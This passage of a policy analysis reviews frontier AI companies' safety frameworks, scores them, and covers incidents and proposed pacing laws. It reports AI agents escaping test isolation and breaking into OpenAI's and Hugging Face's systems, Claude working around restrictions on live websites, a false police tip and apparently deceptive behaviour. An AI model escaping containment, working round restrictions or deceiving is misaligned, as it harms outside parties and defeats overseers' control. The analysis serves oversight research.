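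Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year, so Opus 4.6 cannot have been the original reason, although the timing looks bad. Whatever the reason, the threshold stopped determining what the company had to do once staff could no longer say with confidence that a model was below it.

### The promise to pause

Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's best-known promise, which was not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The new version requires a delay only in narrow circumstances.

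When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it admitted that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and newer models had arrived by the time the trials ended.

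This ambiguity undermined the original plan. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. The evidence was too uncertain for that, especially once politicians turned their attention to competition and growth. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

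According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026), Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause that could have lasted years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made an unreasonable call, but outsiders have little besides his word for that. The same pressure can affect a single experiment. If answering "yes" on a form delays a team by three months, the team will look hard for reasons to answer "no", but it has much less reason to do so if the review takes a few days.

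Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, in an assessment GovAI published as the writers' own view, say they disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only by staff. They would have liked firmer promises in return, such as a minimum budget for safety work or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

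Other critics say Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the change a matter of trust and points out that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if it would be dangerous. Some critics say that Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. In their view, a company that can rewrite a rule whenever the rule is inconvenient has not committed to anything.

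The earlier versions of Anthropic's policy give each side some support. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise was therefore never unconditional, but a reader in 2023 could reasonably have thought the exception was unlikely to apply. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the restrictions.

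How much the company lost by dropping the promise depends on how the promise worked. Karnofsky thinks it worked mainly because staff would have been embarrassed to miss a goal that their leaders had announced. If so, a published goal with no threat of a pause might work nearly as well. That seems plausible when the goal is to build a better filter in six months, but less so when reviewers conclude that a profitable run should stop.

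Later revisions in 2026 strengthened some oversight. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But the company adopted five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, so anyone checking a decision from that period first has to work out which version applied.

### Changed rules at other companies

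Google DeepMind revised its framework with much less explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and found that the wording had become weaker or vaguer in several places.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | A substantial acceleration, such as double the 2020–2024 rate | A substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
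| Who decides | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Safety cases after release | The company will update them | The company may update them if it considers this necessary |
| Rivals' models | No provision | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help justify deployment |

These changes make Google DeepMind's conduct harder to check. Without a specific test, such as whether AI progress has doubled from its 2020–2024 rate, nobody can settle whether an acceleration from unspecified historical rates is "substantial". The changes do not prove that the company became less careful, since a company can simplify its public document while keeping strong internal procedures.

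xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a more worrying change. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. The company also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had committed to share its evaluation results.

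Larger rivals have also published safety reports late or only for some models. Google made an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI's reason may have been sound, but the case shows that whether a model gets a safety report can depend on who classifies it.

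OpenAI has also applied precautions early. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level for biological and chemical weapons, although it lacked definitive evidence. In August 2026 it restricted work with Astra before confirming that the model had reached the Critical level. Like Anthropic's use of ASL-3, these cases suggest that companies can act before they are certain when a rule specifies the danger and they have a precaution ready.

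An exploratory run might produce a danger that no rule covers. The first version of OpenAI's framework set up a team to look for new categories of risk, because its list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Saying "we may" scored lower than saying "we will". Two researchers gave the first scores and two more checked them for consistency. The four areas in the table count equally towards the total.

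| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Finding risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
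| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is ambitious. A fairer target is what companies have already shown to be possible. A company that adopted the best written practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

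The worst result for exploratory research concerns unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having a process to find them, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead, with ten scoring at least 50%. On paper, most of them have a way to decide what to do once someone raises a concern, but little in place for noticing a new kind of problem.

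SaferAI is not neutral, because it developed the framework behind the criteria and helped write the policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considered more than the published frameworks. A company with weaker models can also make strong promises easily, since it may never have to keep them.

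The scores measure what companies committed to in writing, not whether they kept those commitments. Anthropic's top score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced soon after the assessment. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining that revision at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not done for theirs.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger research model that only its staff could use. OpenAI's technical report describes the tests as routine. Staff had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do, and they relied on isolated computers to contain the models. The agents got past the isolation and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and then Hugging Face's. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve the test.

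In May, agents had already used a software store inside OpenAI to communicate with one another, which nobody had planned. In early July, agents compromised the same store and caused an outage. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the protections it uses for its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

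OpenAI's published framework did not require a separate review of this test, because the company uses such tests to find out whether a model needs stronger precautions. The word "routine" also suggests that nobody singled the plan out for special attention. Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated the model suggests a reviewer should have asked what would contain the agents if they proved much better at hacking than expected.

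The usual screening questions might have missed the danger. The team could honestly have answered that the agents had no internet access and would not share their work, since the plan allowed neither. A better question would have been what unexpected things agents had already done in the same environment. After May, a truthful answer would have contradicted the plan. But a reviewer can only get that answer if someone records strange events and connects them with later proposals.

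Like OpenAI, Anthropic trusted its test environment too much, and evidently so did the UK AI Security Institute, an independent evaluator. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions from its own tests that July, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). In early August, the institute reported that new models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its routine hacking tests, and that some of their behaviour appeared deceptive.

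On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had slowed development, but accounts differ on what it paused. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a two-week pause in model testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (2026) and 刘 both describe a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The second account is probably right, because 刘 attributes it to OpenAI's own post. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' question about when the slowdown had begun.

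In February, Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. The pause is some evidence against that view. OpenAI slowed down partly because a threshold in its framework required more protection for Astra, even though investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly. But it paused only after a break-in at another company, and smaller training runs continued.

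### Real websites and the ROME agent

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

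In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". No trigger based on compute, loss or dangerous capabilities would have picked out Haiku 4.5, because the danger came from giving an ordinary model access to a public web form.

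Of the three cases, only the ROME agent's began in training. Staff learned of the agent's unrequested actions from firewall alerts, which could detect only behaviour that crossed the network. When Stelling and colleagues checked, Alibaba had not signed the 2024 Seoul international commitments on safety frameworks or published a framework.

| Incident | Did the company's published policy require a review of the plan? | Did one take place? | A question that could have exposed the risk |
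|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests | No | Probably not as a special step, since OpenAI calls the tests routine | What have agents done unexpectedly in this environment before? |
| Claude on real websites | No, because Anthropic's policy schedules reports on models and does not cover each test | Unclear | Can the model submit anything to a live website? |
| ROME's training | No, because Alibaba had no published framework | Unclear | Which outside systems can the agent reach, and who will see what it does there? |

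None of these questions requires a forecast of the model's abilities. A reviewer could have answered the last two by inspecting the setup, probably within the half-day that a quick look takes. A review might not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's staff might have allowed web access anyway, since a model needs web access or something like it to practise using the web. But they could still have blocked the model from submitting forms, or given it copies of the sites.

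### Anthropic's delay and its proposals for law

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

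Neither the delay nor the 14-day wait was a review of an exploratory run. The delay affected a large pretraining run, the kind whose results are usually easiest to predict, while smaller-scale research continued. The 14-day wait begins only after a model exists. It gives specialists more time than the 24 hours they had with Mythos Preview, but some of that model's worst behaviour appeared only once many people were using it.

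*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for American law, covering risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of frontier development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage that comes closest to a review before training, under which companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

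Such a law would go further than any current rule in the United States, but its coverage would still depend on the definition of a new frontier model. A small model with an untested architecture might not qualify, and neither would thirty copies of an old model that share a notebook.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, points out that Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter, at 14 days. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to want the law to require a longer wait than it adopts voluntarily. But even if every company waited 90 days, the effect might be modest.

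Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI might speed up its own development. The project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

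| Measure | Estimated delay | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | Lifland |
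| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period can cause a delay longer than itself because it applies again to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that the total delay is not larger because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one waits. These estimates support one another less than they appear to, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model. Even so, four months is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

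Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement, and judges the measures by how much time they gain. What staff do with that time matters more to a safety reviewer. If Anthropic fixes a serious weakness in its security before the new weights exist, six weeks could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. To judge that, outsiders will need to know what the company fixed.

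### What outsiders cannot see

The public record mostly contains failures and announcements, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether companies stop runs often or never. If a company's reviewers rejected ten plans last year, those experiments produced no models, no incidents and probably no press coverage. A company that reviewed nothing and happened to have no accidents would look the same.

The number of reported incidents is also a poor guide to how careful a company is. Anthropic learned of its four cases of unauthorised internet access only because it searched its old transcripts, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report. OpenAI described the warning signs from May and early July in its report on a later breach that hit another company. Similar events that stayed inside a laboratory may never become public.

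Outsiders cannot easily check the reason for a pause either. 刘 describes readers who asked what evidence they would see that OpenAI had tightened its security, and others who suspected that laboratories might start using safety as an excuse when training runs were going badly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but its announcement would be consistent with either a real safety concern or a failing run.

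Outside reviews narrow this gap only slightly. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has complied with the policy's main procedures. In the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, this review covered whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a Risk Report on time but would not have to decide whether a particular run should have gone ahead.

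A company could inform outsiders better, without revealing much that is secret, by publishing how many proposals it reviewed, changed, refused and let through without a review. Even a very small number can prompt useful questions, as the American health department's total of three pathogen reviews did.
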